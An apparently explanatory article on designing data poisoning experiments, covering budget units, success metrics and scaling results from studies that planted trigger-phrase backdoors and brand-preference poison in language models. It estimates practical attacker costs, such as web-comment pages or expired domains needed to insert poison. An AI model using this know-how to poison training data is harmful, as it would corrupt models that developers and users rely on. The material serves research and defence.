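# Choosing the budget unit and success metric in data poisoning experiments

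## What a data poisoning experiment measures

Data poisoning means manipulating a machine learning model through its training examples. It is a practical concern because developers train large models on more data than anyone can check. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) mentions an image dataset of about 9 million samples and a product dataset of about 233 million, both drawn from many sources that are unknown or possibly insecure. Anyone who can place text or pictures where a developer will collect them has some influence over the finished model, and a data poisoning experiment measures how much. The researcher acts as both attacker and developer. She puts chosen bad examples into a training set, trains a model on it, and records what the model does.

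### The parts of an experiment

A model learns from a collection of examples called a training set. In a poisoning experiment, some of these examples are poison samples, which the attacker wrote or altered, and the rest are clean data. The budget is the amount that the attacker may change, in whatever unit the experimenter has stated. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit the examples. The researcher then tests the trained model on inputs that were not in the training set and compares its outputs with the behaviour that the attacker wanted.

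In each trial, the experimenter chooses a target, makes the poison, trains a model and tests it. Schwarzschild and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as frog, ship and airplane. For each trial, they randomly chose one of ten trained copies of a network, a target image, and the images to turn into poison. They then trained a model on the poisoned set and checked whether it misclassified the target. Most of their figures are averages over 100 trials.

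Trials are far more expensive with language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, in 24 combinations of model size, dataset size and amount of poison. They could afford three runs of each combination, or 72 models in all. The poison was meant to make a model switch to gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. They tested this by running 300 prompts with and without the phrase, because gibberish after the phrase is evidence of an attack only if the same model writes normally without it.

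### Three kinds of attack

Researchers usually divide poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants, and each aim has its own natural measure of success.

A *backdoor attack* makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or an image patch. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to identify any person whose shirt carries a certain symbol. The attacker has to alter the training data and later the input, since someone must wear the shirt. The natural measure is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. One poisoned model can be tested on hundreds of triggered inputs, so a single training run yields a percentage.

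A *triggerless targeted attack* makes the model err on one chosen input that the attacker leaves unaltered. For example, the attacker might want a classifier to label one particular photograph of an airplane as a frog but still recognise other airplanes. Each poisoned model either mislabels that photograph or doesn't. Measuring a success rate therefore requires many trials, each with its own training run, so a good estimate takes a lot of compute.

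An *indiscriminate attack* lowers a model's performance on all inputs. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) gives the example of an attacker who swaps the labels on some of the pictures used to train a classifier to tell dogs from parrots. Since there is no special input to check, the measure is the drop in accuracy on ordinary test pictures, compared with a model trained only on clean data.

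The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) classifies indiscriminate attacks as violations of a system's availability. It classifies backdoor and targeted attacks as violations of integrity, since they leave the system working for nearly everyone but make it fail where the attacker chose. A ten-point drop in accuracy on a clean test set therefore means that an indiscriminate attack has worked, but for a backdoor attack the same drop is a flaw that may expose it. Readers need to know which kind of attack an "attack success" figure describes before they can interpret it.

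The boundaries are partly conventional. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a triggerless attack could target a collection of images instead of one, in which case the sensible metric would be the share of those images on which it succeeds. The metric should depend on the attacker's aim, and the attack's label is only a rough guide to it.

### Success as a function of several variables

It helps to write the result of an experiment as a function:

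S = f(k, n, M, R, t)

S is the measured success, for instance the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attempts that produce the intended behaviour. The poison count k is the number of distinct poison samples, and n is the size of the whole training set, including the poison. M is the model, R is the training recipe and t is the target. Some randomness remains even when k, n, M, R and t are fixed, so S is an average over repeated runs. A published success rate is one value of this function, at the settings the researchers used.

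The budget alone does not predict how often a poisoning attack succeeds, because other experimental settings also matter. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-tested feature collision, a triggerless attack on image classifiers, which succeeded in 92% of trials with 50 poison samples under its original conditions. They then changed one component at a time and kept the budget fixed. Success fell to 4% when the victim was ResNet-18, a more widely used network design, to 51% with a different training procedure that included the usual random crops and flips of the training images, and to 7% when they mirrored the target photograph at test time. These results come from small image classifiers in 2021, so the exact percentages are of historical interest.

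The customary way to state the budget makes matters worse. The poisoning rate is poison samples divided by all training samples, r = k/n, and it collapses two arguments of the function into one number. A rate of 1% may mean 5 poison samples among 500 images or 500 among 50,000. If success depended on the rate alone, multiplying k and n by the same factor would leave it unchanged:

f(k, n, M, R, t) = f(ck, cn, M, R, t) for any factor c

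Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 1% and enlarged the dataset a hundredfold. The success of convex polytope, a triggerless attack, fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor, an attack whose poison samples are meant to look correctly labelled, rose from about 6% to 92%. The rate alone therefore did not predict how well an attack would work. They conclude that the percentage of poisoned data "is not a useful metric for comparisons".

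The result is strong evidence that the poisoning rate is not a complete description, but it does not establish that the poison count is one. Both k and n grew by the same factor, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more poison from the effect of more clean data. Dataset size also affects the quality of the victim, since a network trained from scratch on a few hundred images is a poor classifier even without an attack. More clean data may dilute the poison and also produce a more capable model, and these two effects may not change the attack's success in the same direction.

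At a minimum, then, a report should state two of the three quantities k, n and r, since any two determine the third.

### Terms from language model training

The size of a language model's training set can be measured in tokens, the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that the model reads and writes. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter stage that uses a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples and may teach the model to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

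In both stages, the training program processes the data in groups of samples called batches. After each batch, it makes one small correction to the parameters, called a gradient step. The learning rate sets the size of that correction. In their main fine-tuning runs, Souly and colleagues used batches of 32 samples, a learning rate of 0.00005 and a single pass over the data, so a set of 32,000 samples would take 1,000 gradient steps.

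The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. Comparing two runs that differ only in their seed gives some idea of how much the result depends on those choices.

Training for more passes over the data also increases the number of exposures, meaning how many times the model trains on a poison sample. If a developer trains for three passes on a set with 250 poison samples, the poison count is still 250, but the number of exposures is 750.

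### Compute-optimal training

In practice n and M do not vary independently, because developers give larger models more data. The usual reference point is a result by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and a longer training run, and trained over 400 models to find out. One of their three methods fits the model's loss, its error in predicting text, with the formula

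L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for an ideal model. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. Training costs roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed cost a larger N leaves a smaller D. Minimising the loss under that constraint makes the best N proportional to the computation raised to the power β/(α+β), and the best D to the power α/(α+β). Across the three methods the first exponent came out between 0.46 and 0.50 and the second between 0.50 and 0.54. Both are close to one half, which means that model and data should grow at about the same pace: double the parameters, double the tokens.

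Hoffmann et al. (2022) estimated that the best use of a fixed compute budget is to train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which is 8 billion tokens for a model with 400 million parameters and about 205 billion for one with 10 billion. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute. Researchers now call training at this ratio "Chinchilla-optimal".

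A fixed poisoning rate therefore means more poisoned documents as the training corpus grows. Souly and colleagues write that earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Their own poison samples averaged 1,680 tokens, and the calculation below assumes documents of that length.

| Parameters | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Poison documents at a rate of 0.1% | Share of tokens in 250 poison documents |
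|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 830,000 | 0.00003% |

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents sufficed at every model size they trained. They therefore reject the conclusion that large models are safer. That conclusion follows from the third column only if the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data, because the attacker's task then grows with the model. Some attackers could still reach 0.1%. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that someone who tampered with Wikipedia could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. But training a larger model does not make Wikipedia larger, and the same edits would make up only about 0.027% of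 a corpus ten times as large.

The ratio of 20 is a rule of thumb. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues re-ran the analysis in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) using three interpretations of the original models' sizes, which differed by up to 15.2%, and the ratio stayed near 20 each time. It can be lower on other data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports optimal ratios of about 10 to 12.

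In practice, developers have moved much further away, and in the other direction. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so they have reason to train it well past the point that is optimal for training cost alone. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) puts the median for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters at 1,040 tokens per parameter. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. For that model, a poisoning rate of 0.1% would mean almost 9 million poisoned documents of the length used above, compared with some 95,000 at the Chinchilla ratio.

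Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of data, or roughly 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. Deployed models of similar size may have been trained on at least 25 times the upper end of that range. Applying results from compute-optimal experiments to those models therefore means extrapolating to much more training data, even when the parameter counts match.

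### The decisions in order

To estimate any part of this function, an experimenter first has to choose whether to measure the budget in samples, tokens, share of the data or attacker effort. That choice affects which of k and n to vary in the size test and which to hold fixed. The experimenter then has to account for confounders such as the learning rate, the number of passes and how the poison is spread over batches, since any of these could be mistaken for an effect of size.

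The experimenter must then define success and set a level for it. The required count is the smallest poison count at which success reaches that level, so it is undefined until the level is set. Performance on clean inputs needs a separate measure. The choice of targets and the number of training runs determine how far the result holds beyond the cases tested. Comparison with published work comes last because it requires converting other researchers' units and metrics into one's own, which is possible only after the earlier choices are explicit.

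## Choosing the unit in which poison is counted

Researchers state the attacker's budget in at least seven units, which are not interchangeable because each measures something different about what the attacker has to do.

| Unit | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate by samples | k/n | What share of the training examples must the attacker control? |
| Poisoning rate by tokens | kℓ/D | What share of the text that the model trains on must be poison? |
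| Rate within one class | k/n_c | What share of the examples with one label must be poison? |
| Poison count | k | How many different examples must the attacker write? |
| Exposures | k × number of passes | How often must the model train on poison? |
| Sources controlled | the fewest sources that together supply k samples | How many websites, accounts or contractors must the attacker control? |
| Effort | k/p attempts, or their price | How much work or money must the attacker spend? |

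As before, k is the poison count and n is the size of the training set. A poison sample has ℓ tokens on average, and the whole training set has D tokens. There are n_c training samples with label c, and p is the probability that one attempt to plant a sample in the training set succeeds.

### Where the poisoning rate comes from

Statisticians worried about bad data long before anyone trained a large neural network. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed treating a contaminated dataset as a draw from a mixture, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) sets out in essentially this form:

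P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

In Huber's model, each sample comes from the good distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from Q, any distribution the adversary chooses, with probability ε, the contamination level. A dataset of n samples therefore contains εn bad ones on average. The actual number varies, and *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that the model sets no cap on it.

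The strong contamination model has a hard limit but a more powerful adversary, who sees the good samples and knows how the statistician will analyse them before choosing which to change. *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension* (2024) gives the formal version. If Y_1, …, Y_n are the good samples and X_1, …, X_n the ones the statistician receives, then X_i = Y_i for every i outside some set O, and

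|O| ≤ ⌊εn⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A third model lets the adversary replace P with any distribution within ε of it in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This allows more than Huber's model, because the adversary can take probability away from some values as well as add it to others.

Computer scientists have a similar model, called malicious noise, for learning from labelled examples. In this model, which Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed, a learning algorithm requests examples one at a time. With probability β, the adversary chooses the example and its label; otherwise, the example is genuine and correctly labelled. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes strong contamination as the counterpart, for unlabelled data, of "nasty noise",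 a strengthened form of malicious noise.

All of these models limit the adversary to a share of the data, and a simple average shows why that is often right. Suppose the good values average μ and the adversary replaces k of the n values with the number q. The average becomes

((n − k)μ + kq)/n = μ + r(q − μ), with r = k/n

The error depends only on the rate r and on how extreme q may be. Doubling the dataset leaves the error unchanged if the rate stays the same, but halves it if the count stays the same. An attacker who wants to shift an average therefore needs a fixed share of the data. The same reasoning applies to an attacker whose contribution grows with the dataset, such as a dishonest contractor who labels one example in fifty.

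A neural network may not behave like an average. The most direct theoretical argument for counting poison as a rate in machine learning comes from *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022). Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs m clean samples to make a certain prediction correctly. The paper conjectures that no defence can tolerate more than about n/m poison samples in a training set of n, up to a constant factor. The highest tolerable rate is then about 1/m, whatever the size of the dataset. Intuitively, m samples picked at random from the training set at this rate will include about one poison sample on average, so the learner can't count on getting m clean ones.

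Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for some simple cases. In one, the examples fall into C perfectly separated clusters, and the learner only has to learn which label belongs to which cluster. That takes on the order of C clean samples, and poisoning on the order of 1/C of the data defeats any defence. The general conjecture remains unproven. The conjecture also concerns one test input at a time, so an easy input can have a much higher lethal dose than a hard one in the same dataset.

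Earlier theory that they cite supports the same conclusion. If the poison count grows more slowly than the dataset, so that k/n shrinks towards zero, a defence exists. This is consistent with the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found, because the theory is about the best possible defence and an ordinary training run is not one. The required budget can also fall between a fixed count and a fixed share. The same paper mentions a provable attack that needs to replace only about √n samples when the attacker already has some chance of success without doing anything. Multiplying the dataset by 100 would multiply that attacker's budget by 10.

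### Guarantees stated as counts

Certified defences use the count instead. A certificate is a proof that a given prediction will stay the same unless the attacker changes more than a stated number of training samples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, define the size of an attack as the symmetric difference between the clean training set T and the poisoned one U:

ρ = |T ⊖ U| = |T∖U| + |U∖T|

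One way to count poison is to add the number of samples removed to the number inserted. An altered sample counts as two, since the attacker has in effect removed the original and inserted a new version. A budget of 10 covers ten insertions but only five alterations, so comparing the two as if they were equal gives an error of a factor of two.

The defence divides the training samples into b groups, using a fixed rule that looks only at the sample itself. It trains one classifier on each group and lets the b classifiers vote. An inserted or removed sample affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote, and a changed vote can narrow the winner's lead by at most two. If the winning class has v_1 votes and the runner-up v_2, the prediction is safe against every attack of size up to

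⌊(v_1 − v_2)/2⌋

with one vote more for the runner-up if it would win a tie. If 35 of 50 classifiers vote for "frog" and 12 for "airplane", for example, the certificate is 11.

Levine and Feizi report the attack size that at least half of the test images provably withstand. It was 509 for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, but only 9 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 20 for a set of 39,209 German traffic signs. As shares of the whole training set, these are 0.85%, 0.018% and 0.05%. The traffic signs fall into 43 classes, which average about 900 images each. Twenty samples are about 2.2% of an average class, while nine samples are 0.18% of a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The gap between CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs therefore looks much wider when measured by class.

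These guarantees reduce accuracy on clean data. The CIFAR-10 classifier with the certificate of 9 correctly classified only 70% of clean test images, because each of its 50 voting models was trained on a fiftieth of the data. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can use the whole budget on each test image separately, so a median of 9 does not mean that ten poison samples would cause errors on half of the test set at once.

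The kind of change an attacker can make matters as much as the number of changes. A variant of the same defence, built for attackers who can only alter labels, certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels. It can learn from all the images because it assumes that only the labels could have been altered. The counts of 9 and 392 are both correct for CIFAR-10, but they apply to different attackers.

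*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method and keeps the same budget, a bound on the number of samples the attacker may insert or remove. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that the certificates also hold for backdoor attacks, provided the trigger would not already work on a model trained on clean data.

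A certificate gives a lower limit on the poison count an attack needs, and a successful attack gives an upper limit, as long as both concern the same defended model. A guarantee stated as a count can still grow in proportion to the training set. If each voter needs m samples to perform well, a training set of n samples supports about n/m voters, and the largest possible certificate is half that number. Doubling the data therefore doubles this maximum, which is the growth that the lethal dose conjecture describes.

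### Documents, tokens and exposures

For language models, the rate by samples and the rate by tokens differ whenever poison samples are longer or shorter than the average document. If the average sample in the whole training set has L tokens, then

rate by tokens = rate by samples × ℓ/L

The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments average 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. The number of poisoned documents is the same for their smallest and largest models, but the poisoned share of training tokens falls by a factor of about 22, from 0.0035% to 0.00016%.

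"Document" is a loose unit, though. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied web page comments used as poison. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, and a page with one such comment counts as a poisoned document. But 250 of these comments contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the poisoned text in Souly's 250 documents. Graf and colleagues use 250 as the number an attacker would need. That may be right, but the experiments behind the figure used much longer poison and a different planted behaviour, so a report should give the length of the poison along with the count.

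The number of exposures differs from the poison count when a model trains for several passes or when the training set repeats poison examples. Repetition occurs in the experiments by Graf and colleagues, who tried to make models prefer one brand over a rival. They set the budget as a token rate of 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. The poison for each run came from 40 distinct question-and-answer pairs, so the poison count was 40 regardless of model size. Their smallest model has 65 million parameters and trained on about 2.6 billion tokens, so the lowest rate amounts to about 26,000 poison tokens. At 50 tokens a pair, that is about 520 exposures, or 13 for each pair. The largest model has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the same rate gives about 10,400 exposures, or 260 for each pair.

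An experiment that fixes the poison's share of training tokens can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of poison. When that share was 0.001%, the poison raised the smallest model's preference for the favoured brand by 3.0 percentage points and the largest model's by 11.2. Larger models may be easier to influence, or the difference may arise because the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison.

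Exposures are the natural unit for following an attack during training. Souly and colleagues plot success against the number of poison samples the model has seen so far. They made a single pass over the data, so exposures equal the poison count only at the end of training. Exposures describe what the model learns from, but they are a poor measure of the attacker's effort. The attacker has to write only the samples in the poison count, and the developer usually decides how many passes training makes over them.

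### Classes and sources

Many attacks on image classifiers draw all their poison from one class. The conversion from the rate within that class to the overall rate is

k/n = (k/n_c) × (n_c/n)

In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, an attacker who poisons 10% of one class has poisoned only 0.01% of the whole. Schwarzschild and colleagues give this example and remark that 0.01% is far below the percentages that poisoning researchers usually study. Their own benchmark allows 25 poison samples among 2,500 images in ten classes. That is 1% of the dataset but 10% of the class that supplies the poison, which they consider a large budget for a realistic attacker.

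They reached that judgement by looking at where images come from. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names, they took the first 100 results of a Google image search and counted how many each website supplied. The largest supplier provided 14 of the 100 images for "dog" but only 5 for "frog". To control 10 of the 100 images, an attacker would need one website for dogs, three for frogs, and two for each of the other classes.

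The number of sources is therefore not proportional to the count. If w_1 is the number of samples from the largest source, w_2 from the next, and so on, the attacker needs the smallest s for which

w_1 + w_2 + … + w_s ≥ k

If each source supplies a single sample, s equals k, but s stays small even for a large k when a few sources dominate. Counting sources suits an attacker who takes over websites or bribes contractors, because gaining access is the difficult part and adding more poison samples from the same source takes little extra effort.

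### From a count to a number of attempts

An attacker who posts text on the public web can't be sure it will end up in a training set. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs k/p attempts on average to get k poisoned documents into the set. Graf and colleagues estimated p for comments on web pages by multiplying three probabilities.

The first is the probability that a page has a place for comments at all. They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for language models, and found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of them. The second is the probability that a comment survives when software reduces the page to plain text. They replaced existing comments with poison in stored copies of the pages, ran a standard extraction program, and found the comment in 71.9% of the results. For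 the third, they ran the pages through the filters of the Dolma 3 dataset. Of the pages that reached each step, 28.8% passed the general quality rules, 40.4% passed the check for English, and 47.1% passed a classifier that scores quality. Together that makes 5.5%. The whole chain is

p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, 250 documents require 250/0.0013, or about 192,000 pages.

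The sampling error in the first stage is negligible with so many pages. The assumptions matter far more, as shown by the calculations below, which use figures from the same study.

| What one assumes | p | Pages for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| The published estimate | 0.13% | 192,000 |
| Only pages that accept comments without an account | 0.03% | about 850,000 |
| Only pages with a comment system count as attempts | 4% | about 6,300 |
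| The developer also has a model rewrite the text, and the poison is gibberish | 0.0016% | about 16 million |

The second row uses a separate count from the study's appendix, where 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) allowed posting without an account. The share is rough because this sample is much larger than the one in the main text and the study does not reconcile the two. The third row shows that "attempt" needs a definition. Most of the 192,000 pages have no place for a comment, so an attacker would visit them without posting anything. Counting only posted comments gives a figure about 30 times smaller from the same data.

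The last row matters because the figure of 250 comes from an attack that makes models produce gibberish. Some developers now use a language model to rephrase web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this on pages that had passed all the filters, the gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. The value of p for web comments therefore depends on what the poison looks like.

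Other uncertainties are unquantified. For good ethical reasons, the researchers posted nothing on real websites and tested posting only on a simulated site of their own. The estimate therefore leaves out spam protection that isn't visible in the stored page and the chance that moderators delete the comment. It also starts from pages that Common Crawl has already collected, whereas a real comment would have to stay up until the crawler's next visit. These omissions all make p too high. But the filters come from a single dataset, and a developer with laxer filters would let more through. The figure of 192,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for one pipeline. The study's introduction gives p as 0.15%, which would make the figure 167,000.

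Even if p were exact, k/p would give only the average number of pages needed. An attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of at least 250 documents would need about 213,000 pages, assuming that each page succeeds or fails independently. Pages that share a comment system probably don't, which would raise the number needed.

For some routes, p is practically zero. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots in stored web pages and found no text advertisements in them, because advertisements load only when someone opens the page in a browser. An attacker could buy any number of advertisements and still add no text to a dataset built from such pages.

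### From a count to a price

The best-known prices come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), though they are now out of date. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user must download the pictures. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed, so anyone who bought those domains could choose what users download. The researchers added up the cost of such domains and estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

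For $1,000, the share was at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 pictures. Roughly 17 times the money bought only five times the data, because the cheapest pictures are bought first. Across the datasets studied, the share that $1,000 would buy ranges from 0.02% to 0.79% in the paper's text and from 0.01% to 0.61% in its table, which includes three datasets released later. The two ranges differ little compared with how far both exceed what an attack needs. In a test on the researchers' own copy of LAION-400M, altering 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases.

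Such an attack can cost far more than a fortieth of $60, because the attacker can't change the captions and so needs pictures whose existing captions suit the purpose. For their test, Carlini and colleagues picked pictures from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, or up to a dollar for each useful picture, compared with about 0.15 cents for pictures bought in bulk. A price per sample therefore means little unless the attack can use the samples.

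They also estimated from past edits, without making any themselves, that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles when Wikipedia makes its regular public copy. If each attempt had a 6.5% chance of success, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,800 edits, though the estimate doesn't account for blocked accounts, limits on editing speed or later filtering. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so 6.5% of its articles would be about 0.004% of that dataset's documents.

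After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the image datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish fingerprints of their pictures, and the most popular download program added an option to reject any picture that doesn't match. Many users may leave this option off, because harmless changes such as resizing also alter the fingerprint. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints.

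### Which unit to put first

The main budget unit should be the one that limits the attacker. This can be found by asking how the amount of poison would change if the developer doubled the training set by collecting more data in the same way. A contractor who writes 2% of the examples would also write 2% of the larger set, so the right budget is the rate. Someone who has written 250 web pages would still have 250, so the right budget is the count, or the number of attempts if most of them fail. For an attacker who has broken into three websites, the right budget is the number of sources. If the attack only works with poison from one class, the limit is usually the share of that class the attacker can reach, which can't be seen from the overall rate.

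A paper should report the other units beside the main one, so that readers can compare its result with experiments that used a different budget. Most take no extra work to report. For the largest model in Souly et al., the full statement would be 250 distinct documents, 250 exposures from one pass, 420,000 poison tokens, and 0.00016% of the training tokens. Attempts and prices need more care, since they depend on an estimate of p for one route, one kind of poison and one set of filters. The paper should calculate these separately and state those assumptions, so that a reader with a better estimate of p can redo the division.

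## Testing whether count or fraction decides success

The best unit for describing an attacker may differ from the variable that decides how a model responds. For example, the same 250 web pages from an attacker may lose their effect in a larger training set. To test this, an experimenter has to vary the poison count and the dataset size independently.

### A grid of counts and dataset sizes

In the simplest design, the experimenter picks several poison counts k and several dataset sizes n, then trains at least one model for every combination. Each cell in this example grid shows the poisoning rate for one combination.

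| | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| k = 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| k = 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

The count stays fixed along each row while the dataset grows a hundredfold, so measured success will be the same across a row if the count alone decides it. The rate stays fixed along each diagonal, such as the three cells at 0.1%, and success will be the same there if only the rate matters.

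Real results can fall between these two patterns, so it helps to ask how fast the required count K grows with the dataset:

K(n) = C·n^γ

Here C is a constant and γ is the exponent to estimate. With γ = 0 the attacker needs the same number of poison samples regardless of dataset size, and with γ = 1 the attacker needs a fixed share of the dataset. The provable attack mentioned earlier, which needs about √n samples, has γ = 1/2.

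A single series of runs gives only part of the answer. Let a be the change in success when k rises by 1% and n stays fixed, and b the change when n rises by 1% and k stays fixed. More poison usually helps, so a is positive. If more clean data dilutes the poison, b is negative. To keep success level while n rises by 1%, the attacker must raise k by −b/a percent, so

γ = −b/a

A fixed-count series measures b. If success stays flat, γ is zero, provided that success isn't stuck near 0% or 100%. If success falls, dilution is reducing it, but the series cannot show how much extra poison would offset this, because that depends on a.

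A fixed-rate series raises k and n together, so it measures only the sum a + b. If success stays flat, γ is 1. If success rises, γ is below 1, which fits equally well with no dilution and with a required count that grows almost as fast as the dataset. If success falls, either γ is above 1 or the larger dataset changed something else, such as the quality of the model.

With a full grid, the experimenter can estimate both effects at once by fitting

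ln(S/(1 − S)) = c + a·ln k + b·ln n

where S is the success rate and c is a constant. This uses the information in partial successes, which a simple pass or fail throws away.

The spacing of the counts limits how precisely pass-or-fail results can determine γ. Suppose neighbouring counts differ by a factor s, the largest dataset is R times the smallest, and the required count falls between the same two neighbours at both sizes. Then γ can lie anywhere between −ln s/ln R and +ln s/ln R. If the counts double at each step and the dataset size varies a hundredfold, γ is uncertain by 0.15 in either direction. An experimenter can reduce this uncertainty by spacing the counts more closely or by widening the range of n. Widening the range of n takes much less compute in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

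### The 2021 test on image classifiers

The fixed-rate experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues followed one diagonal of such a grid, from 5 poison samples among 500 images to 500 among 50,000. Its full results for four attacks, two triggerless and two backdoor, look like this:

| Attack | 5 in 500 | 25 in 2,500 | 100 in 10,000 | 200 in 20,000 | 300 in 30,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
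| Convex polytope (triggerless) | 100% | 98% | 82% | 76% | 55% | 26% |
| Feature collision (triggerless) | 46% | 67% | 72% | 76% | 72% | 78% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 30% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 43% | 55% | 56% | 59% | 53% |

The standard errors are roughly 4 to 7 percentage points, so the large changes are not noise. None of the four rows is flat, as all would be if the rate alone decided success. A short series can be misleading. With the clean-label backdoor, an experimenter who stopped at 20,000 images would have concluded that the attack hardly works at a rate of 1%, whatever the dataset size.

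The count alone does not explain the results either. If it did, the first row would mean that a hundred times more poison made convex polytope weaker, but in a separate test at a fixed dataset size, its success rose with the count. The four attacks also ran under different conditions. The convex polytope test retrained only the last layer of a finished network, whereas the clean-label backdoor had to work on a network trained from scratch. Part of the backdoor's jump at the end may reflect a better classifier rather than more poison.

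Two appendix tables in the same study happen to form part of a grid of poison counts and dataset sizes. Both use a network pretrained on other images, with its features fixed and only its last layer trained on the poisoned set. One table holds the dataset at 2,500 images and varies the count, and the other holds the poisoning rate at 1%. They can be combined to compare success at the same count in a small dataset and a larger one.

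| Poison count | Larger set | Feature collision, 2,500 images | Feature collision, larger set | Convex polytope, 2,500 images | Convex polytope, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 images | 23% | 10% | 24% | 19% |
| 100 | 10,000 images | 59% | 23% | 38% | 19% |
| 250 | 25,000 images | 93% | 14% | 49% | 2% |

At a fixed count, more clean data weakened both attacks, in some cases drastically. For feature collision, the poison rate predicted success better than the count did here. At a 1% rate, the attack's success stayed between 10% and 23% in every set from 1,000 to 50,000 images, which suggests a γ near 1. The bottom row exaggerates the contrast because all the poison comes from one class and the small set has only 250 images per class, so 250 poison samples replace the entire class. The row for 100 samples doesn't have this problem and shows the same trend.

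These are small classifiers from 2021, but they show that whether count or fraction decides success can depend on the attack. One plausible reason is that clean data directly counteracts these triggerless attacks. The target is an ordinary photograph, so every additional clean picture that resembles it pulls the classifier back towards the right label. Clean data does not counteract a backdoor with a rare trigger in this way, because samples without the trigger contain no information about what should follow it. Another possible reason is that a network with fixed features, where only the last layer is trained, may behave more like the average discussed earlier, where only the share of bad values matters, than a network that can adjust all its parameters. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test either explanation.

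### Pretraining from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents in the training data of the 72 models described earlier. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on a Chinchilla-optimal dataset, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. For each combination of model size and dataset size, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training text, with three seeds for each count.

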